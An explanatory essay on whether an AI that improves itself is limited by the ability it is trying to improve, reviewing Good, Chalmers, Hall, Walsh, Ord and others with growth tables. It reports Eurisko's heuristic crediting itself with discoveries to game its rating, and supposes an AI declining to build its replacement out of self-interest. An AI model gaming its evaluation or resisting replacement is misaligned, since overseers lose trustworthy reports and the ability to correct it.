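# Must an intelligence that improves itself rely on the ability it is trying to improve, and does this make an intelligence explosion less likely?

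## The question and the terms needed to follow it

An intelligence explosion is a speed-up of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, in which years of advance happen within months or less. The usual route to one is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same, with or without human help. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, but academics paid it little attention for decades. People discussed it mainly on internet forums and in popular books, as the philosopher Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010). It has since become a practical matter. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and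 Microsoft.

A machine that sets out to make itself smarter has only its present intelligence to do the work with. Suppose that human engineers need thirty years to build a machine exactly as clever as they are, and then give it the job of building something cleverer. The machine has roughly the same ability as the engineers, and its job is no easier than theirs was, so there is no obvious reason it should need less than another thirty years. But if it eventually succeeds, its successor will start the next step with more intelligence than either the machine or the engineers had. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two observations matters more, though some critics think that both rest on a confusion.

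### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes directly from this that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

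Later philosophers filled in two missing steps between the premise and the explosion. The first is that the machine can outdo itself as well as its makers. Chalmers reasons that if people designed the machine, and it can design something better than anything people can design, then it can design something better than itself. The second is that the improvement must repeat. The philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good leaves it implicit that a first AI builds a second, the second a third, and so on. Chalmers argues that for the series to continue, a system significantly more intelligent than its maker must also be able to create something significantly more intelligent than its maker could have created. He derives this from what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent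 systems, and he regards that thesis as the most crucial assumption of the argument.

Good's ultraintelligent machine is skilled at designing machines by definition, because it must surpass humans at all intellectual activities, including machine design. A machine that beat every human at mathematics, medicine and law but was a mediocre AI engineer would not be ultraintelligent in his sense, and his argument would not apply to it. So Good does not show that a very clever machine could improve its own design. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reads him as assuming that there is one unambiguous thing called general intelligence and that machines can have it. Readers who accept this assumption will find it natural to infer design ability from intelligence, while those who doubt it will want evidence that machines with one also have the other.

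Good had already published a homelier version, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where the ability to design comes from schooling. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, he proposes, then at slightly greater cost one with that of a baby Newton. Educate it, teach it "its own construction", and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. The result would be an "explosive" development in science, and a note explains the word: "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. He also worried that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Recursive self-improvement in the usual sense covers both cases, the machine that alters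 itself and the machine that builds a new one. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

### The ability that improves and the ability that gets better

The improving ability is whatever is used to make a better AI, such as the ability to write code, choose experiments, or notice why a result came out wrong. The improved ability is whatever gets better as a result. In Good's argument, intelligence is both, which is why each improvement seems to lead to the next without outside help.

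Chalmers shows that the argument can do without this. Suppose a capacity G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with G. Suppose also that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that some other capacity H, which people care about, rises when G rises by enough. Then, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban intervenes, G will explode and H will rise with it. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. The loop could start with a system of modest overall intelligence, provided it had enough G. The argument does not show that every capacity would explode. Chalmers thinks that skill at science is likelier to be tied to G than happiness is, and the link has to be checked for each H.

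With the two roles apart, the main answers to the puzzle are easy to tell from one another.

One camp holds that the improving ability and the improved ability are the same, and that this is exactly the trouble. A mind that improves itself has only its present ability to work with, so each improvement is as hard as the original invention. This is the bootstrapping objection. Its ancestor is a dictum from AI and cognitive science, the "bootstrap fallacy", which Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces to decades of learning programs that ran out of steam at a disappointingly low level. Hall isolates the logical point underneath. Grant that humans can, given enough time, build an AI that is their equal. That AI can then build its own equal. Nothing in this implies that either of them can go on improving without limit. (Hall himself finds the case for unlimited improvement the stronger one.)

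Good and Chalmers start from the same premise, that the thing being improved also does the improving, but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that each gain immediately helps produce the next. Unlike the engineers in the example above, the descendants of their machine would become cleverer as they worked.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) rejects an assumption both camps share, arguing that the case for an explosion confuses the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at that task. A program that gets better at recognising speech does not thereby improve the learning method that trained it. On this view, a machine's rising abilities do not support the argument for an explosion unless someone shows that they include the ability to improve AI.

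### Faster, better or more numerous

"A better AI" is ambiguous too. Chan and colleagues write of successors that could "outnumber, outpace, and outperform humans", and those are different achievements.

A speed gain gives the same thoughts in less time. Hall calculates that if chips keep improving at their historical rate, ten years of progress would let a program of human intelligence run 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could then read an average book in one second and produce a human's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall admits that it is hard not to call such a program more powerful than a human, but the slow version would eventually have produced the same output. Chalmers therefore stipulates that speed alone does not count as intelligence, and treats a "speed explosion" as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, although each would contribute to the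 other. Walsh, adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

A quality gain, by contrast, lets a system have thoughts that the earlier system could not have had, however long it took. For example, a dog would need a quality gain to play chess.

A developer that has trained an AI system can also run many copies of it at once, limited by its computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. They divide the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) OpenAI can generate in a day, on the order of ten trillion, by the about 500,000 tokens that models used on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. The estimate could be ten times too high or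 too low, and it assumes systems that match human experts at AI research and cost no more to run than today's.

These differences matter to the puzzle. The thirty-year engineers' machine may be unable to think of anything its makers could not, but a million copies of it, each running at a hundred times human speed, could do far more thinking than its makers did. Whether they would reach the next step any sooner depends on how much of the work consists of thinking, and on whether more thinking of the same quality is enough. Ord observes that much of the recent mathematical work on the subject leaves out quality. It measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, so the equations describe growth in the amount of AI labour. He calls this a "labour explosion" and notes that there is still no actual model of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how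 a single measure of progress should weigh greater efficiency against new capabilities, and that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

### What counts as an explosion

People who argue about whether an intelligence explosion will happen often have different events in mind. Walsh uses the word "singularity" to mean that a machine becomes able to redesign itself, and its intelligence then grows exponentially and quickly exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Chan and colleagues mean that years of AI progress are compressed into months or less. Ord focuses on the mathematical shape of the growth, particularly two shapes steeper than an exponential.

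Suppose a measure of ability starts at 100. In linear growth, it gains the same amount every month, here 10 points. In exponential growth, it gains the same percentage every month, here 10%. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising. The last row uses Ord's illustration of 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on.

| Growth | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
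|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 160 | 220 |
| Exponential | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 177 | 314 |
| Super-exponential | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 577 | about 31,000 |

The rows are identical after one month and still fairly close after three, which suggests that it would be hard to tell from early data which kind of growth is under way.

Exponential growth is not necessarily fast. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and would still take twenty years if it doubled every two years. Walsh's definition therefore depends as much on "quickly" as on "exponentially", and Thorstad reads most authors as having steeper growth in mind.

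The steepest kind of growth is singular growth, in which the quantity in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. In a toy version that Ord recounts from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers run on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The super-exponential row in the table becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Many economic models do not distinguish the two kinds of growth, because in their equations anything steeper than an exponential is singular. Ord argues that this is an artefact, and that singular growth is much harder to get, since the time taken by each turn of the improvement loop would have to shrink towards zero. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, because the models would stop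 fitting reality before that point.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its pace, so their definition is independent of all of these. Suppose AI made ordinary progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, so that each year brought a decade of advances. This would be an explosion by their definition, though it need not be super-exponential. Ord raises this case as a warning that a plain speed-up could be dangerous enough. Walsh, by contrast, rejects runaway exponential growth, but in 2016 he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

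### The problem of choosing a scale

Another difficulty with growth curves is that they require numbers, and intelligence has no natural unit of measurement. Even if everyone agreed which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide by how much.

Chess shows this best because playing strength in chess is well measured. Players have Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a chess program gains 400 points every ten years, its rating rises linearly, while the same program's odds of beating a fixed opponent rise about tenfold every ten years, which is exponential growth. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so papers that call chess progress linear could equally well have called it exponential.

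For intelligence in general, too, whether growth looks explosive depends on the scale used to measure it. Walsh notes, as a quibble, that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts that for any measure on which the argument for an explosion succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore admits only measures that fit well enough with what people intuitively mean by "far more intelligent". This is reasonable, but it leaves a good deal to intuition.

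Ord shows that singular growth remains singular when a measure is replaced by its logarithm, because if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Super-exponential growth may not remain super-exponential under the same change. Some measures can also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time a system runs before making a mistake becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes at one particular kind of task, which would be useful but far short of infinite intelligence.

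Defining an explosion as years of progress in months avoids most of this, because it measures progress in calendar time. If a system that people would otherwise have built in 2036 arrives in 2027, it is nine years early, whether we state its ability in rating points or in odds. But someone has to estimate when the system would otherwise have arrived, and nobody can observe that date. Chan and colleagues leave a precise test for an explosion to future work.

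## The case that each improvement is as hard as the first invention

The bootstrapping objection grew out of learning programs that stalled, and Hall asks whether they failed for reasons peculiar to them or for reasons that apply to every learning machine. He says the programs lacked "universality", a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. There may be no such level, in which case every self-improving machine eventually stops improving. It may also exist but lie a little above human level, so that a machine as clever as its makers would get stuck at their level.

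Hall sets out three arguments against universality before giving his own view.

### Minds that learn and then stop

Crows, parrots, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, and housecats house-train their kittens, but each species has a ceiling on the concepts it can form. Hall observes that chimpanzees will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. He applies the same argument to people, who learn language and much else in fixed phases as children and then settle into an adult understanding that changes little. No known mind, human or animal, improves itself without limit, so people who think a machine could do so need to explain how.

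The chimpanzee is good evidence that a mind can learn a great deal and still be unable to build a learner, but it is weaker evidence about more capable minds. Humans have almost the same genes as chimpanzees, yet by Hall's figures there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees, a number that human births could match in about eight hours. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, and their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. Modest differences between brains seem to have greatly changed what their owners could invent, so the failures of minds below some threshold are a poor guide to minds above it. Animals also cannot open up their own brains, change something and test the result, while a program can at least try to do this with its own code.

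### AM and Eurisko

The argument from experience usually relies on two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall finds this ironic, because the programs came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

AM, a program from 1976, made discoveries in mathematics. It began with 243 heuristics (rules of thumb for choosing what to try next) and some concepts from set theory. It stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. To find a new concept, AM altered one of these tests and looked for things that passed. For instance, the test for a set of sets checks that an object is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM eventually got from sets to arithmetic.

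Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) why this worked and why it stopped. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp program often yields useful mathematics. But AM built new concepts out of old ones, and their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Changes to programs of that length seldom produced anything useful. AM needed new heuristics for the fields it had opened up and could not find any. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown regard this as its ultimate limitation. AM is therefore a poor test of self-improvement, because its heuristics stayed the same while its discoveries made further discoveries harder to reach.

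With Eurisko, Lenat tried to improve the heuristics as well. At first he let them operate on one another, and the results were terrible. A heuristic could run to more than a page of Lisp, so it had the same problem as AM's later concepts. Over six years he broke the heuristics into small standard parts, averaging three lines instead of sixty, and Eurisko began to produce useful new heuristics.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a wargame with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. Eurisko simulated battles between its own designs and drew new design rules from the results. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 huge ships. Eurisko won with 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

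Lenat had a large part in this. He reviewed the results after every twelve hours or so of machine time, removing heuristics he thought bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. Eurisko did worse when it tried to improve itself directly. Lenat had designed it to be able to rewrite its own control code, but this "always resulted in bugs". He found that one new heuristic, which had reached almost the highest possible rating, was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever something valuable turned up. He eventually had to protect a small part of the code from changes by the program. In 500 hours of running on elementary mathematics, Eurisko found 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to the field. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) notes that the "automated super-mathematicians"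 AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

Eurisko did get somewhat better at improving itself, but a person supplied much of the judgement and reorganised its knowledge when the search stalled. This supports the objection for programs of the 1980s, but extending it to all machines is riskier. When Hall wrote in 2007, programs that write programs were among the least developed parts of AI, and he expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That forecast is now out of date, because some AI systems write most of their makers' code.

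### The cost of learning fast

Hall's last argument is that no learner fast enough to be useful can learn every kind of pattern. Any finite set of observations fits countless patterns, so a learner needs some prior preference for one kind over another, which researchers call an inductive bias. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow. A program that assumes every relationship is a straight line can learn one from two points, but will never learn a curve. It is also more likely to settle on a local maximum, an answer better than its near neighbours but much worse than the best. A learner with a weak bias cannot handle sizeable problems.

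This is convincing for a learner whose bias never changes. A self-improving system might change its bias, though, or build a successor with a different one. Hall's example of a process that escapes AM's fate is evolution. Evolution searches, builds a structure, and thereby enlarges the space of things to search next, so it ought to have run out of steam with single-celled life. Since it did not, Hall infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to borrow it. (Evolution took billions of years, so the example is no help on speed.)

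Hall nevertheless sides with universality, mainly because science as a whole seems to have no limit on what it can learn. He suspects that the average person may be just below the required level, and that before unlimited improvement could begin, AIs would need the ability of research scientists and a community of their own. He therefore expects any takeoff to be slower than others have imagined.

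### Chiang's ladder

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021) considers what recursive self-improvement would require of humans. Someone with an IQ of 300 would have to work out how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350. That person would then have to solve the harder problem of getting from 350 to 400, and so on. Raising someone from 70 to 100 should be easier, but none of the many people with IQs of 130, or the few with 160, has managed it. Nor can they make animals more intelligent. Chiang suggests that raising anyone's intelligence may require an IQ of at least 300. Even then, such a person might only be able to bring others up to 200, which would be an amazing accomplishment but would not lead to further improvements.

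People's failure to make even the easier improvements in Chiang's example is a problem for the view that the ability to design minds simply comes with being intelligent. But those people are trying to alter a brain, whereas an AI would be altering software. Engineers have made AI systems far more capable without learning how to raise anyone's IQ by 30 points, so the failure to improve brains does not predict that an AI would fail to improve software.

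Chiang also gives an example from software. A compiler translates a programmer's source code into something a machine can run. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces faster programs, and compiles it with the old one. The new compiler is itself slow, because the old compiler produced it. The programmer then uses it to compile its own source code and gets a version that is fast as well. Programmers have done this since the 1960s and call it bootstrapping. The gain comes only once, because compiling the same source code again produces an exact copy of the fast compiler. Any further gain has to come from a person who writes better source code, since running faster does not help a compiler invent a better one. The example leaves open what would happen if the gain were in the ability to do AI research.

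### Luck

In the forum post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Alexander Kruel doubts that intelligence is what produces great advances. He grants that intelligence has advantages over evolution, since it can aim at a goal, think ahead, run experiments and copy others' solutions. But he argues that both rely on "dumb luck" to discover things nobody knew to look for, and that a dramatic improvement in intelligence would need such discoveries. Even Einstein, he says, was lucky to be born at the right time. Kruel compares intelligence to a searchlight. A more intelligent mind has a brighter light, but the distance to the next discovery may grow as fast as the light's reach.

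If he is right about luck, each attempt still has some chance of producing a discovery, and whoever makes twice as many attempts can expect about twice as many discoveries. Lenat reports that in Eurisko's work on three-dimensional microchips, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. He adds that at one in a billion, the task would have been unsuitable for automation in the 1980s. So where trials take few resources, whoever can run the most of them has the best chance of a discovery, and that is likely to be a machine.

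The searchlight argument is better because it concerns how quickly the chance of another discovery falls as discoveries accumulate. Kruel has no measurement of this, and at least one of his examples is out of date. He asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a reader later replied that one now had.

### Work against workforce

The speed of improvement depends heavily on how fast the work grows from one step to the next. Suppose that 1,000 human researchers take 100 years to build the first AI system that can do their job, a total of 100,000 researcher-years, and that each new generation of AI doubles the effective workforce. The second step then has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, and the third has 4,000. The table gives the length of each step in years under different assumptions about how much more work each step needs than the one before.

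| Work needed at each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 times as much | 100 | 75 | 56 | 42 | 7.5 |
| Twice as much | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 times as much | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | about 3,800 |
| 4 times as much | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 51,200 |

The top row shows the bootstrapping objection taken literally, with every improvement exactly as hard as the original invention. The tenth improvement still takes only about ten weeks, because by then the workforce is equivalent to 512,000 researchers. All the steps together take less than 200 years, however many there are. Even when each improvement is 50% harder than the last, the steps keep getting shorter. In general, if the work grows by a factor g at each step and the workforce by a factor m, each step takes g/m times as long as the one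 before, so the steps get shorter unless the work grows at least as fast as the workforce.

So an intelligence explosion is still possible if each improvement is only as hard as the first. To block one, improvements would have to get harder at least in proportion to the gain in ability.

The novelist Ramez Naam argues for a premise of this kind in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. This cannot be right on his own assumptions. If a team with ability 1 can build a mind with ability 2, that mind can do twice as much work in the same time, so it should be able to build a mind with an ability of the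 square root of 8, or about 2.8.

A follow-up post by Naam starts from a mind of ability 1 that can create one of ability 2. If difficulty rises as the square of ability, the series runs 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and levels off at 4, but only because each generation gets the same amount of time. With as much time as it needs, each generation could build one twice as able as itself, though each doubling would take twice as long as the last. Progress would then slow without reaching a ceiling, as in the bottom row of the table. Gwern objects that Naam also holds computing resources fixed, when a capable AI might obtain more.

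Yampolskiy writes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that mathematicians have proved, for some classes of problem, that improving an existing solution is as hard as starting afresh. If AI design is such a problem, each generation gets no head start from the last. But such proofs usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and Gwern points out that approximate answers often take far less computation. By 2007, for example, programmers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible, although finding the very shortest is notoriously hard.

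The calculation simplifies a good deal by assuming that work divides perfectly among any number of researchers and that no step has a minimum length. A field can also move from one row to another. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes an analysis of AI software in which doublings speed up until the returns worsen, and then slow down. The top row is probably too optimistic for computer chips, since Ord notes that keeping them on their historical trend has required more and more labour.

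### Whether a mind can take even one step beyond itself

Some critics make a stronger claim, that a mind cannot produce anything more intelligent than itself. If so, no workforce, however large, could complete the next improvement. Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve problems of a certain difficulty, but can after changing its own code. The change could count as part of solving the problem, so the program was able to solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption that it could not. Put informally, an agent that could produce a more intelligent agent "would already be as capable as that new agent".

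This argument uses "able" very broadly, to include whatever the program could do after any amount of self-modification. In that sense, a schoolchild is already able to solve differential equations, since she could grow up and study them. Under this definition no machine could ever surpass itself, but an intelligence explosion could still happen, because an explosion depends on how soon a system can do things. Hall compares a self-improving mind to a growing animal, which eats in nibbles when small and in gulps when large. Given time, the small animal could have eaten all the same food.

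Yampolskiy also reports a result by Mahoney about algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that can generate a given output. In a chain of programs that each write the next, the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because anyone with the first program can recover the nth by running the chain and counting to n, a number that takes only about log n digits to write down. A program with no outside input therefore adds almost no information to itself. But ability can grow greatly without new information. The rules of chess are short, and a program that starts with only the rules can become a strong player by playing against itself. A program that runs experiments also gets new information from the world.

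The claim that nothing can make something more capable than itself is false as a general principle. Evolution has no intelligence and produced human minds, and chess programs beat the people who wrote them. These examples don't rule out a narrower claim, that human-level intelligence falls just short of what it takes to design a better general intelligence. Chiang's hypothetical person with an IQ of 300, who can only bring others up to 200, would have the same problem at a higher level. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. If so, a workforce of the first kind could double any number of times without ever designing a more intelligent AI.

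## The case that using one's own intelligence is what drives an explosion

People who expect an explosion focus on the end of a step of self-improvement, when the machine has improved the ability it uses to improve itself and can use the gain in the next step. The bootstrapping objection concerns the machine at the start of a step, before it has made that gain.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. He buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and thinks he has discovered compound interest, since he has used his earnings to raise his earnings. But he spends the $500 too, so his cumulative earnings still grow in a straight line, by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. To get exponential growth, he would have to keep reinvesting the interest in more bonds. Yudkowsky likens the single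 bond to a compiler that speeds itself up once.

He also proposes telling a strong feedback loop from a weak one by adding to the thing that is growing and seeing how much faster it then grows. In 2008 Intel's engineers already used computers to design better chips. Yudkowsky guessed that if someone had given them sealed computers from 2018, chips would have doubled in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. (A reader replied that he underestimated how much chip design depends on simulation.) But if the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they made, chips from six doublings ahead would make them think 64 times as fast, and their progress would speed up too if their instruments and factories did. We therefore learn little from the fact that AI developers use AI unless we also know how much faster they would work if the AI were better.

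### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers sets out the case for an explosion in three premises. The first is that there will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. The second is that AI will soon lead to AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The third is that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. "Soon" means within decades, and all three premises assume that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

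He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

The second premise bears most directly on the bootstrapping objection. Chalmers expects the first AI to come from an "extendible" method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, for instance, and the designers of a learning algorithm can refine it or train it for longer. Chalmers notes that having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot produce geniuses by improving how they conceive children. Copying a brain is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent than the original. If the method is extendible, engineers who took thirty years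 to build their first machine may need less time to build a better one, because they spent much of the thirty years finding the method.

This is plausible, but it accounts for only a small part of the progress needed to reach AI++. Chalmers does not expect any single method to lead all the way there, and Walsh doubts even the first extension, because improvements to learning algorithms have been slow and hard-won.

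The third premise covers the rest of the distance by induction, a kind of proof in which each step guarantees the next. Call the first AI+ AI1 and its maker AI0, which may be human. Let δ (delta) be the gap in intelligence between them, and count any gap of at least δ as significant. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI1 is significantly more intelligent than AI0.
2. By the proportionality thesis, AI1 can create something significantly more intelligent than anything AI0 could create.
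3. AI0 could create AI1, so AI1 can create a system that exceeds AI1 itself by at least δ. Call it AI2.
4. AI2 is significantly more intelligent than AI1, so the same reasoning leads to AI3, and so on until some system is AI++.

Everything except step 2 is definition and logic. The thesis in step 2 only has to hold for one type of AI, provided that each system of that type can build another of the same type, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Chalmers suggests that AI++ might mean 100 times human intelligence. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, reaching that level takes 49 generations, so the thesis could fail at the fiftieth without affecting the conclusion.

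### How the gains add up

The conclusion depends heavily on how each gain compares with the one before. The table shows four imaginary series of AI systems. Each series starts at an ability of 100 and gains 10 points in the first generation.

| Gain in each generation | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 10 | Gen. 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the current level | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 259 | about 1.4 million | none |
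| Always 10 points | 110 | 120 | 130 | 200 | 1,100 | none |
| 10 points, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on | 110 | 115 | 118.3 | 129 | 152 | none |
| Half the previous gain | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | just under 120 | just under 120 | 120 |

In the top two rows, δ is a fixed percentage and a fixed number of points, respectively, and ability grows without limit in both. The bottom row follows an example from Walsh, who points out that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed level. Even if the first gain in that row were 50 points instead of 10, ability would never double.

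Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number although its terms shrink towards zero. Shrinking gains therefore do not imply a ceiling. The third row uses this sum, and for the first two generations nobody could tell it from the fourth. But this kind of growth is extremely slow. Ability takes 12,367 generations to double in the third row, compared with eight in the first. Unless the generations also became very short, such a machine could keep improving for ever without an explosion.

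The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the induction, arguing that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a gap of at least δ at every step, which rules out a series like the bottom row. The reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real AI systems would behave as the thesis requires. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on his paper focused on it.

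Chalmers's own evidence for the thesis is fairly thin. He thinks that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of well over 10%. He argues that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had a relatively small advantage over an average person in the ability to design things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. He also doubts that AI systems would get stuck at a local maximum, because there are so many ways to change a mind and because a designer can jump to a promising design that is some distance from the current one. Thorstad concludes that this defence fails to overcome the case for scepticism. The Turing example shows that a small advantage in a designer can have large effects at one level of ability, but the thesis requires similar effects in one generation after another.

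Chalmers retells a parody, offered by a teacher in the audience at one discussion, that shows why the form of Good's argument is not enough. It defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, the parody goes, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. But a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. An AI designer, unlike a teacher, can change the equivalent of the pupil's brain. This is a good reason to take Good's argument more seriously than the parody, but it is a fact about AI design that does not follow from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

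### An ability that amplifies itself

The induction assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that one can measure it in very different systems. Many people doubt this, so Chalmers offers a second version that relies on the self-amplifying capacity G instead of intelligence.

Let G be a system's level of this capacity, and let G′ be the highest level of G in anything the system can create. The capacity is self-amplifying if people can create a system with a higher G than their own and if, from the human level up, a system with a higher G than another also has a higher G′, by at least the same factor. Suppose that people have a G of 100 and can create systems with a G of up to 110. A system at 110 has 1.1 times the G of people, so the best system it can create must have a G of at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. A system at 121 can in turn create one with a G of at least 133.

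This definition makes the ability that does the improving the same as the ability being improved, but it does not show that any real ability, even programming, fits the definition.

It also doesn't show that G is something people care about. An AI might keep getting better at writing AI software while remaining hopeless at medicine. Chalmers therefore also needs a link between G and H, the ability people do care about, so that raising G far enough can produce any level of H. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but he warns that this pattern may not hold among machines. This raises a version of the question of whether the two abilities are the same, namely whether they rise together.

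The premise is easier to satisfy than it first appears, because G need only be correlated with the ability to create systems that have H, not with H itself. For example, Chalmers finds it implausible that skill at design makes a machine happy, but somewhat more plausible that it enables a machine to build happy ones. Similarly, a superb AI engineer that knew no medicine might still be able to build an excellent AI doctor. This argument is fairly convincing, but it only helps if there is a G, meaning an ability that amplifies itself, for H to rise with.

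In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter mostly agrees with this analysis. He adds that because the analysis avoids defining intelligence, we cannot use it to work out what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like, or what it would mean for their intelligence to explode.

### What Chalmers thinks could prevent it

Some obstacles would prevent any useful ability from amplifying itself. Human intelligence might be close to the highest level possible, or people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the limit. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, ability would level off about 21% above where it started. He argues that even then, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain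 in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

It is also possible that an ability does amplify itself but nothing else of interest improves with it.

The remaining obstacles could stop anyone from using the ability. A war could halt research, as could a shortage of energy or money. Shortages of resources end most feedback loops in nature. Governments might ban the work, or an AI might decide that building its replacement was not in its interests, which Good also worried about. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. When he raised the subject at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. These obstacles have no bearing on the bootstrapping objection, since a ban could stop self-improvement whether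 it was easy or hard.

### Reinvesting in the mind itself

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the question as one about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, run faster or find better algorithms, and each of these gives it more or better thinking to use next. He calls these gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment. To describe how large they might be, he borrows k from nuclear physics, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies down if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

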